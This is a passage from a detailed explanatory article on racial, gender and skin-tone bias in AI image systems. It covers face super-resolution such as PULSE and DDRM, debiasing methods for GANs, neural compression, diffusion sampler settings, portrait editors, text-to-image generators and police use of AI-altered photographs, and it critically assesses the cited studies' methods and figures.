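After training on UnfairFace, all five methods made few errors on white faces and many more on all other groups. Southeast Asian and Indian faces, the two rarest groups in training, had the highest error rates. Training on FairFace made the error rates more equal, but statistical tests still rejected the hypothesis of equal treatment for every method.

### How much depends on the method

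DDRM improved the most with FairFace. Its error rate fell by 32 percentage points, and its output went from the most unbalanced of the five to the most balanced. PULSE's error rate fell by only 6 points. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but PULSE still got the category wrong more often than right. Posterior sampling's 2-point improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

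Changing the method can help as much as changing the training data. On UnfairFace, switching from PULSE to posterior sampling cut the error rate by 32 points, the same reduction that DDRM got from better data. The two versions of pSp allow a closer comparison because they share a generator. For ordinary pSp trained on UnfairFace, using the fairer training method cut the error rate by 10 points, switching to FairFace cut it by 19, and doing both cut it by 26. LeCun was writing about PULSE, but these results fit his emphasis on data much better for pSp and DDRM.

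Changing the training data barely affected posterior sampling, which is surprising because the correct posterior depends on how common each group is. Laszkiewicz and colleagues do not explain this. Their version may have relied heavily on the pixels and only weakly on what the model had learned about faces, which would also fit its blurry output. DDRM is also designed to sample from the posterior, yet it had the highest error rate on UnfairFace, so a method's stated goal does not reliably predict its bias.

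PULSE produced the sharpest images but had the highest error rate. On the automatic naturalness score, where lower is better, PULSE scored 3.80 after training on FairFace, fair-pSp 4.74, posterior sampling 5.45 and DDRM 6.78.

Balanced data did not fix every detail. The methods trained on UnfairFace failed to reproduce headscarves and bindis, the marks that some South Asian women wear on the forehead. Headscarves were still blurry after training on the balanced FairFace dataset. A racial category can contain thousands of photographs but few people wearing a particular garment.

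### Inputs that contain almost no information about race

The team also tested the methods on inputs that contain almost no information. They averaged all the test faces in each category and shrank each average to 4 by 4 pixels, which gave seven inputs. PULSE, posterior sampling and DDRM then reconstructed each input 100 times. The team could not include ordinary pSp and fair-pSp because they always produce the same output for a given input.

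| Method | Output imbalance, UnfairFace | Output imbalance, FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 5.67 | 2.43 |
| Posterior sampling | 2.85 | 0.24 |
| DDRM | 5.20 | 0.08 |

With UnfairFace, the largest deviations from equal shares imply that about 97 percent of PULSE's faces were white, compared with 94 percent for DDRM and 71 percent for posterior sampling. With FairFace, posterior sampling and DDRM produced faces from most categories about equally often, although Black faces were still rare.

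With balanced training photographs, PULSE stopped producing white faces altogether. Almost all its outputs fell into two categories, Southeast Asian and Latino, and the larger made up about 63 percent of the total. Balancing the data changed which of the seven groups PULSE produced most often, but did not make its outputs even across them.

A pull toward the average face could explain this. With seven equally sized groups, that face probably has a medium skin tone and mixed features, which a classifier might well label Latino or Southeast Asian. Similarly, in the cats-and-dogs experiment, PULSE treated the two species unequally on single-pixel inputs even when its generator was balanced.

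The inputs may still have contained some information about skin colour, since the average of 200 Black faces is probably darker than the average of 200 white faces. This information should have made the outputs more varied, so it cannot explain why PULSE kept returning the same two groups.

The test is also strict for methods trained on UnfairFace, which is over 80 percent white. If an input contained no information about race, a perfect posterior sampler trained on this set would return white faces over 80 percent of the time and fail the test. Equal shares are a reasonable goal, but a method that faithfully reproduces unbalanced training data cannot reach it.

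### Size, labels and resolution

FairFace is more than four times the size of UnfairFace, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. The two datasets have fairly similar numbers of white faces, but UnfairFace has fewer than 4,000 photographs of everyone else and FairFace has about 75,000. The methods may have improved because minority groups made up a larger share of the data, because there were many more photographs of them, or both. Training on a balanced set of 20,000 photographs would help separate these explanations.

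The two StyleGAN2 generators that PULSE searched had similar Fréchet inception distances, 5.89 for UnfairFace and 5.61 for FairFace, so the smaller set did little harm to overall image quality. But a score for the whole output is weak evidence about a group with ten photographs, so it does not settle whether balanced training data reduces the bias.

The race classifier is another source of error, as it is only about 71 percent accurate on FairFace. The team reduced the problem by testing only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, but could not do the same for the outputs. If a method always returned a new person from the correct category, and the classifier were right 71 percent of the time on these faces too, the measured error rate would still be 29 percent. By that rough standard, fair-pSp and posterior sampling could improve only slightly, while PULSE's 59 percent error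 rate was far too high for the classifier to be the main cause.

The penalty in fair-pSp also relies on a race classifier, so the encoder could have learned to produce features that such classifiers recognise without preserving race equally well for human viewers.

The outputs were 128 pixels wide, compared with 1,024 for the original PULSE, because FairFace's photographs are 224 pixels wide. The team also tried to measure skin tone, but found the estimates inconsistent and unreliable on FairFace. The results therefore show how often perceived race changed, as judged by software, but not how much lighter the skin became.

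### Giving rare photographs more weight

Developers who cannot collect a large balanced dataset can give some existing photographs more weight than others in training. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) combines a large unbalanced set with a small reference set that has the desired proportions. Neither set needs labels for gender or race. As in OpenAI's correction for its safety filters, a classifier learns to predict which set an image came from. Its estimates, adjusted for the different sizes of the two sets, determine the weight of each image in the large set.

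Suppose women make up 90 percent of the large set and half of the reference set. An ideal classifier would give each photograph of a man a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1) and each photograph of a woman a weight of about 0.56 (0.5/0.9). The two groups would then count equally in training.

Choi and colleagues tested this weighting on CelebA with BigGAN, another GAN design. When 90 percent of the large set was female, weighting reduced the gender imbalance in the output by 49.3 percent, compared with treating all photographs equally. The reduction was 23.9 percent when 80 percent was female, and 32.5 percent when the team balanced gender and black hair together. These figures are averages over reference sets from a tenth of the size of the large set up to the same size. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces.

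Image quality fell slightly. Choi and colleagues also warn that other kinds of variety can decrease, because the extra minority faces come from a small number of photographs. They did not test the method on race. In FFHQ, raising the Black share from 4 percent to one seventh would require a weight of about 3.6 for each photograph of a Black person. Black faces would appear more often in training, but they would still come from the same 2,800 or so photographs.

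### Training a generator to cover every photograph

Weighting changes how much a group counts, but a GAN can still leave out some of the group's faces. The matching step that Yu and colleagues added to StyleGAN2's training makes such gaps costly. For a photograph x and a pool of generated images G(z_i), the additional penalty is

min_i ‖F(G(z_i)) − F(x)‖²

F converts an image into a list of visual features, so the distance reflects similarity in appearance more than exact agreement between pixels.

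The team trained StyleGAN2 on 30,000 CelebA photographs, applying the penalty either to every photograph or only to a chosen minority. They measured recall, the share of real photographs that resemble something the generator can make. Of the faces, 6 percent had eyeglasses and 2 percent were bald.

| Training | Recall, eyeglasses | Recall, bald | Fréchet distance, all faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary StyleGAN2 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 9.4 |
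| Penalty for every photograph | 0.74 | 0.67 | 11.6 |
| Penalty for people with eyeglasses | 0.90 | – | 13.5 |
| Penalty for bald people | – | 0.84 | 13.3 |

Better coverage came with a worse Fréchet distance over the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues argue that this distance is an incomplete measure, since precision, which reflects how realistic the images are, rose in every version in the table. Training also became more complicated, because the software had to search for new matches every 20 passes through the data.

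In a test directly relevant to PULSE, they searched StyleGAN2's latent space for the best reproduction of each real photograph and found larger errors for features that were rare or varied in appearance (rank correlation 0.75). On photographs outside the generator's training data, the minority penalty reduced the average search error for people with eyeglasses from 0.352 to 0.288.

A generator trained this way might make more minority faces available to PULSE. But these searches matched a full photograph, which rules out most alternatives. With a small image, a majority face could fit just as well, and the search could still return it. Yu and colleagues tested four minority groups, none of them racial, and recall does not measure how often a generator produces a group.

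### Drawing balanced faces from a trained generator

It is also possible to leave the generator alone and choose its latent vectors differently. Tan and colleagues did this with StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, in four steps:

1. They generated 50,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for an attribute, such as whether the face looks Black.
2. They took the 2 percent with the highest scores and the 2 percent with the lowest, and found the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of latent vectors.
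3. They moved random vectors onto the boundary and then a fixed distance beyond it, to whichever side they wanted.
4. They discarded the faces that the classifier still put in the wrong group, and fitted a probability distribution to the remaining vectors so that they could draw as many new ones as they needed.

If w is the original vector and n is the direction at right angles to the boundary, the move in step 3 is

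w′ = w − (n · w)n + αn

The middle term moves the vector to the boundary, and α, set to 3 or −3, determines how far past the boundary it goes. Only the component along n changes, so in principle the face keeps its pose, age and other features.

The team drew equally from the two sides, which reduced the imbalance score for Black faces from 0.603 to 0.0003. If the scores use natural logarithms, the Black share rose from about 2 percent to within 1.5 percentage points of 50 percent. When the team balanced race, age and gender together, the score for Black faces fell from 0.726 to 0.016.

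The method needs no new photographs or retraining, but it needs a classifier for each attribute. In this experiment, the classifier that scored the final faces had also helped to select them, so a good result was partly guaranteed. Selecting faces that a classifier recognises confidently could also leave out people whose appearance is less typical of their group. Tan and colleagues say the faces remained diverse and support this with example images.

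### How often PULSE changed the balanced faces

Tan and colleagues then tested PULSE on their balanced faces. They shrank each face to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged it with PULSE and ran the classifier again. PULSE changed the perceived race of 76.4 percent of the Black faces, 34.3 percent of the Asian faces and 0.5 percent of the white faces.

Three quarters of the Black faces changed category, even though the inputs had four times as many pixels as a 16 by 16 image. White faces almost never changed category, which is strong evidence that lost pixels are not the only cause.

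The other attributes followed a similar pattern. PULSE removed eyeglasses from 89.8 percent of the faces that had them and added them to 0.3 percent of those without. It changed the age group of 29.5 percent of old faces and 3.3 percent of young ones. Rarity does not fully explain these errors, since eyeglasses are much more common in FFHQ than Black faces, but PULSE failed to preserve them more often. Thin frames nearly vanish in a small image, whereas skin colour remains clearly visible.

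Because StyleGAN2 generated the original faces, the test nearly separates faces the generator cannot make from faces the search fails to find. It does not fully separate them if PULSE searched the first StyleGAN, as its public code does, because that model might be unable to make some faces that StyleGAN2 can. The classifier may also have mislabelled some faces, although it would have to be very inconsistent to produce a 76-point gap.

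Resampling alone would not fix the bias in PULSE. It changes which latent vectors are drawn at random, but PULSE finds its final vector by searching. Starting from a balanced set of vectors might help, since a search can end near where it began, but it would not remove any tendency of the search to favour majority-group faces.

### Spreading samples evenly without labels

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, proposed a way to resample a generator without a classifier. Their method treats the generator as a patchwork of simple linear maps. Each map takes a small region of the latent space and stretches or shrinks it onto the surface formed by all the images the generator can make. In a region where A is the matrix of the linear map, the volume changes by the factor

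√det(AᵀA)

Training tends to devote a lot of latent space to common images and little to rare ones, so the regions for rare images stretch more. MaGNET draws from each region in proportion to its stretched size. If two regions take up equal space but one stretches three times as much, ordinary sampling draws equally from both, while MaGNET draws 75 percent of its samples from the one that stretches more.

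*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) reports that MaGNET produced 41 percent more male faces from StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, and describes MaGNET's output as provably uniform and free from bias. However, the proof is about uniformity over the surface of possible images, not across groups of people. A group whose photographs vary more in clothing, background or hairstyle can cover more of that surface and so make up a larger share of the output.

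The gender result may be an example of this. The classifier used for FairStyle labelled 42 percent of StyleGAN2's faces as male. If MaGNET started from that share, an increase of 41 percent would bring it to 59 percent, well past an even split. MaGNET used different software to identify gender, so its starting share may have been lower. The method also depends on the generator having learned the true surface, because it cannot produce a face the generator cannot make.

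The same team's *Polarity Sampling* (2022) raises the stretching factor to an adjustable power. Like truncation, this controls the balance between quality and diversity, so choosing the setting with the best-looking faces could again reduce the number of minority faces.

Most later methods also leave the generator unchanged. *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes* adds a small module that converts random numbers into generator inputs that produce each group equally often. *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods* (2024) takes pairs of StyleGAN2 faces that differ in age or gender and samples new faces along the line between them in latent space. Sampling enough of these to balance gender also largely balanced the age groups.

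*Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) applies a similar idea to a diffusion system that generates images from text and a rough scribble. Small changes to the scribbles steer the portraits toward a chosen mix, though people would not recognise those changes as signs of gender or age. The experiment did not cover race, and CLIP both defined the targets and counted the male faces, so its biases affect the result. The researchers note that the technique can skew a generator's output as well as balance it.

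## The same colour shift in compression, diffusion models and portrait editors

Neural image compression can also lighten dark skin, although it doesn't search as PULSE does and seldom uses a GAN. An encoder network turns an image into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. When the code is very short, the decoder has to fill in much of the face from what it learned in training.

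### Dark skin in compressed faces

Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine compression systems on faces of 64 by 64 pixels. Training such a system minimises

D(x, x̂) + λR

where D is the difference between the original x and the rebuilt image x̂, usually the mean squared error. R is the length of the code in bits, and λ sets how much each bit counts.

At about 0.02 bits per pixel, close to the lowest rate in the study, a face takes up 82 bits, while a 16 by 16 colour image of the kind PULSE enlarges has 6,144. Shrinking an image also keeps the average colour of each block, but an encoder keeps whatever lowers the training loss most. An efficient code uses few bits for common features and many for rare ones. If 4 percent of the training faces have dark skin, recording dark skin ideally takes 4.6 bits, while recording lighter skin takes only 0.06. With 82 bits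 for the whole face, the encoder may save space by leaving out the dark skin.

The usual measures of image quality, PSNR and SSIM, were almost identical for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier for each of six features (skin type, eye type, hair type, hair colour, nose width and lip fullness). They ran these on the rebuilt faces and defined bias as the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across racial groups. For skin type, they counted a result as correct if it was any of the six Fitzpatrick types that made up at least 5 percent of the face's racial group. An African face that shifted from type 6, the darkest, to type 5 still counted as correct, but one that shifted to type 3 did not.

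As the codes got shorter, accuracy on skin type fell sharply for African faces and stayed fairly steady for the other groups. African faces also lost their hair type more often, and Asian faces lost their eye type more often. Diffusion-based systems had the largest bias on skin type, and the one GAN-based system had the smallest. The order was reversed for eye type, so a developer who chose a system by its skin-type results could make the bias against Asian faces worse.

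Human annotators confirmed part of the lightening. Their accuracy on African skin types dropped by 32 percent from the original photographs to the most compressed versions. The classifier's accuracy dropped further, and blur seems to be one reason. Blurring the original photographs without compressing them led the classifier to reassign more than 30 percent of African faces to skin types that are rare in that group, compared with at most 6 percent of faces in any other group.

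### Balanced training for compression

The team trained the systems on CelebA, whose faces are mostly white, and on two racially balanced datasets, FaceARG and FairFace. Training on FaceARG, which has more than 175,000 images from four groups, reduced the bias of a system called Joint at medium code lengths, but not at code lengths below about 0.1 bits per pixel. FairFace did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it, although it had helped all five super-resolution methods that Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested. Qiu and colleagues suggest that FairFace's varied poses make its faces harder to compress, and that its racial categories may contain an uneven mix of skin types.

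They then trained one system only on African faces, and the bias remained. In their test dataset, 58 percent of African faces have skin type 5 and 39 percent have type 6, the darkest, so they argue that the system learned to favour type 5. This can't be the whole explanation, because both types count as correct for African faces. The classifier handles blurred images poorly, which may have turned a slight lightening into an error.

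Training only on type 6 faces kept the skin much closer to the original, though the classifier still assigned 30 percent of type 6 faces to type 3. A decoder trained this way would presumably make lighter-skinned people too dark. A separate decoder for each skin type would avoid that, but Qiu and colleagues point out that most face photographs aren't labelled by skin type.

### How a diffusion model generates an image

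A diffusion model learns by removing noise. During training, software mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1, where the photograph is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. A network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it, and repeats this for a few to a thousand steps.

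The training penalty is again a squared error, so the best prediction corresponds to an average of all the photographs that could be under the noise. At the start, this average is a blur of the whole dataset. As the noise clears, fewer photographs remain possible, and the image settles into one face. With a perfect network and small enough steps, each kind of face would appear as often as it does in the training data, so an ideal diffusion model, like an ideal GAN, would copy an imbalance without making it worse.

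### Sampler settings

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied only the sampler, the procedure that turns the network's predictions into an image. Some models were trained on handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where most examples of a digit shared a colour. Another was trained on FFHQ faces chosen so that nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They measured how often the images matched the association in the training data or, for the lawyer prompt, the stereotype.

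Guidance, the setting that makes an image follow its prompt more closely, had a clear effect. If s(x | y) is the direction in which image x becomes more probable given the prompt y, and s(x) is the same direction without a prompt, the sampler follows

s(x | y) + w · [s(x | y) − s(x)]

where w is the guidance strength. Stronger guidance usually gives better-looking but less varied images. In these experiments it also gave more biased ones. With weak guidance and few steps, the association was weaker than in the training data, and with strong guidance it was stronger.

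Guidance therefore resembles truncation in StyleGAN. Roos and colleagues found a similar effect for gender and background colour, but they did not measure skin tone or run the test on race that Maluleke and colleagues suggested.

The two settings need not favour the same group, however. Truncation favours the overall majority, whereas guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes images that match the prompt from other images. Suppose that white people make up 70 percent of the people in pictures of doctors but 50 percent of the people in all pictures. In a simplified calculation that considers only race, guidance with w = 1 changes the odds among generated doctors to

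(0.7² ÷ 0.5) : (0.3² ÷ 0.5) = 0.98 : 0.18

or 84 percent white. If white people also made up 70 percent of the people in all pictures, the share among doctors would stay at 70 percent however strong the guidance. Real samplers follow this formula only roughly.

When Roos and colleagues increased the number of steps Stable Diffusion took to generate an image, the share of lawyers who matched the male stereotype rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent. The share who didn't match it fell by about three quarters. An automatic score for image quality levelled off early while the bias kept rising, so a developer could use fewer steps with little loss of quality. But the researchers think short runs are less biased because numerical errors push some images toward rare results. More steps probably produce images closer to what the network learned.

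Some samplers add fresh noise while generating an image. Roos and colleagues expected this to produce rare images more often, but in the digit experiments it strengthened the bias. They suggest that most paths from noise to image lead to the majority, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths. With a perfect network and exact steps, extra noise would not change the proportions of majority and rare images, so some error in the network or the steps must also contribute.

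Comparing generated images with training data can mislead. Roos and colleagues cite research by Seshadri and colleagues on gender in Stable Diffusion, which had appeared to amplify stereotypes strongly. Much of this apparent amplification came from comparing short, gender-neutral prompts with the detailed captions in the training data, but some remained after Seshadri's team corrected for the mismatch.

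### Model depth

Making a diffusion model deeper can amplify an imbalance in its training data, even without a prompt or guidance. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CelebA with two to six encoding blocks, the stages that convert an image into an increasingly abstract summary. They generated 10,000 faces and counted the men, who are a minority in CelebA. They also measured variety with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look.

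| Encoding blocks | Male faces | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 41.68% | – |
| 2 | 40.33% | 22.91 |
| 2, in a larger network | 40.85% | 23.26 |
| 3 | 39.18% | 23.17 |
| 4 | 37.22% | 25.65 |
| 5 | 30.36% | 28.03 |
| 6 | 28.85% | 29.12 |

The shallowest models nearly matched the male share of the training photographs, but in the deepest that share fell by almost a third. The larger two-block network was a control. In a parallel experiment with handwritten digits, a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one behaved much like the small two-block model, so depth seems to matter more than size.

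Hakemi and colleagues compare a diffusion model to classifying an item by a vote among its nearest neighbours. A shallow model resembles a vote among a few neighbours and a deep one a vote among many. If 40 percent of training faces are male and the voters are chosen at random, a single voter gives a male result 40 percent of the time, a majority vote among three does so 35 percent of the time, and a majority vote among nine 27 percent. The vote exaggerates the majority for the same reason that the best guess in the cats-and-dogs example was always a dog. A diffusion model does not hold votes, but the analogy predicts the direction of the results.

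Unlike truncation, extra depth made the images more varied on average while the minority shrank. A developer who relied on LPIPS to detect lost diversity would have chosen the model with the fewest men. The study did not measure race or skin tone. The clearest evidence on race for diffusion models in face super-resolution still comes from DDRM, which had the highest error rate of five methods after training on mostly white faces.

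### Portrait editors

When a portrait editor starts from a sharp photograph, lost pixels cannot explain a change in skin colour. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors that change a photograph according to written instructions: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. The test used 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial categories, two genders and six age groups. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, which gave 5,040 images in total. Half the instructions concerned occupations, such as senior executive, and half concerned situations, such as using a wheelchair. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

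Depending on the editor, between 62 and 71 percent of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the originals. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black people, 54 percent for East Asian people and 44 percent for white people. In one example, an instruction to show a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan and altered the texture of her hair.

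Two AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, compared each result with its original and scored skin tone from 1 (much darker) through 3 (no change) to 5 (much lighter). If the two scores were at most one point apart, the final score was their average, rounded to a whole number. Otherwise the team used Gemini's score and flagged the image for human review. Any final score above 3 counted as lightening.

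The rounding rule makes lightening look more common than it is. Scores of 3 and 4 from the two models average 3.5, which rounds up to 4 and counts as lightening, but scores of 2 and 3 average 2.5, which rounds up to 3 and counts as no change. The scoring instructions also told the models the race of the person in the original, which could have influenced their answers.

Human raters saw roughly a third as much lightening as the AI models' scores indicated. Three people scored each of 500 edited images, and their average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI models for the same images. The figure of 62 to 71 percent is therefore probably too high. The difference between racial groups is better supported, because it also appeared in the human scores (p < 0.001).

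The 44 percent rate for white people suggests that some of the lightening affects everyone. When instructed to create a professional portrait, an editor may add brighter light, which lightens skin in the picture without changing its reflectance. Seo and colleagues did not measure colour directly and recommend doing so in future work.

Perceived race changed much less often than skin tone. The table shows how often the judges scored the change in race 3 or more, on a scale from 1 (same) to 5 (complete change).

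| Original portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Each racial group had only 12 portraits, so their ranking could easily change with different people. But the gap between white people and most other groups is much larger and appears with all three editors. The score does not record which race a person seemed to become, so the evidence for a drift toward white faces comes from the lighter skin and individual examples.

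The team then added a description of the person to the instruction, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones". With FLUX.2-dev, they report that the score for changed race fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The reported reductions average 0.87 across the seven groups, which is too large to be an average over all the images. The editor's average score was 1.62 without the descriptions and the lowest possible score is 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The reductions may cover only the portraits that had changed noticeably. The descriptions also lowered the editors' scores for carrying out the requested edit by 0.43 points on a five-point scale.

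Seo and colleagues do not say what causes the drift. All three editors used guidance at strengths from 4 to 6, so repeating the test at several strengths would show whether guidance strength contributes.

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) found more mixed results in a much larger test, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, which covered about a million images from six editors. They applied four edits in a row to photographs of celebrities, such as changing the hair colour and then adding a hat. The editors made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, and almost all the editors made more of these changes to dark-skinned men and to old people. But only Qwen-Edit and Flux-Dev were consistently biased by skin tone in how well they preserved a person's identity and carried out the edits.

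These findings do not contradict those on lightening, because Nair and colleagues counted unrequested changes only to hair, facial hair, glasses, hats and head position. An editor could have lightened every face without adding to the count. They measured identity with face recognition software, which might still match a person whose skin had become somewhat lighter.

### Skin tone in text-to-image generators

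Text-to-image generators usually start without a photograph, so any bias shows up in the people they depict. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. Each model generated 400 images for each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". A classifier labelled 96.4 percent of the 3,200 people as white. It labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 people as Black and none of Gemini's.

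The people in Gemini's images nevertheless had darker skin. Their average on the Monk scale, where 10 is the darkest, ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1 depending on the prompt, while GPT's stayed near 3.5. Before measuring, Balestri evened out the contrast, corrected the colour cast using the background, and masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The measurements still included make-up on the cheeks. About 94 percent of the people in Gemini's images were women, often with visible blush, compared with 29 percent in GPT's, so make-up may account for part of the difference.

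Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell produced more white people than US census figures would predict, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced fewer. All three produced too few Black people. The classifier labelled someone as Black in only 172 of Imagen's images, about 1 percent. Imagen fell short of the census figure for Black people for every prompt where that figure was above 5 percent.

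The generators also differed widely in the skin tones they gave Black people. On a scale from 0 to 100, average skin lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen. The prompts all asked for a plain identity photograph, which should have limited differences in lighting. Imagen depicted few Black people, and those it did depict had relatively light skin.

Stable Diffusion's skin tones had already become darker in an earlier release. Wilson and colleagues compared three versions using prompts that described people with 93 stigmatised identities, such as having a disability or a mental illness. Skin tones from the newest of the three, SD XL, were 13.53 percent darker on average and about 30 percent less varied than those from versions 1.5 and 2.1. Because the prompts described stigmatised people, the change strengthened the association between stigma and dark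 skin, so the darker average is not necessarily an improvement.

### AI-altered photographs from the police

Two police agencies withdrew AI-altered photographs in September 2026, though skin colour is not known to have been an issue in either case. In Auckland, New Zealand, a staff member used AI on a photograph of a recovered bass guitar because the instrument looked "too blurry", according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). The police's Facebook post described the bass as a Fender worth $4,299, but the altered picture showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Readers noticed the mismatch, and the police deleted the post after questions from the broadcaster RNZ. The edit also broke the police's AI policy.

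In the other case, the sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected to a break-in at a motor speedway. Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, reports that the office took the image down and that Sheriff Drew Robinson ended the use of AI to enhance photographs of suspects. The Auckland readers could check the logo against the description in the post, but someone looking at a sharpened picture of an unknown suspect has nothing to check the face or its skin colour against.
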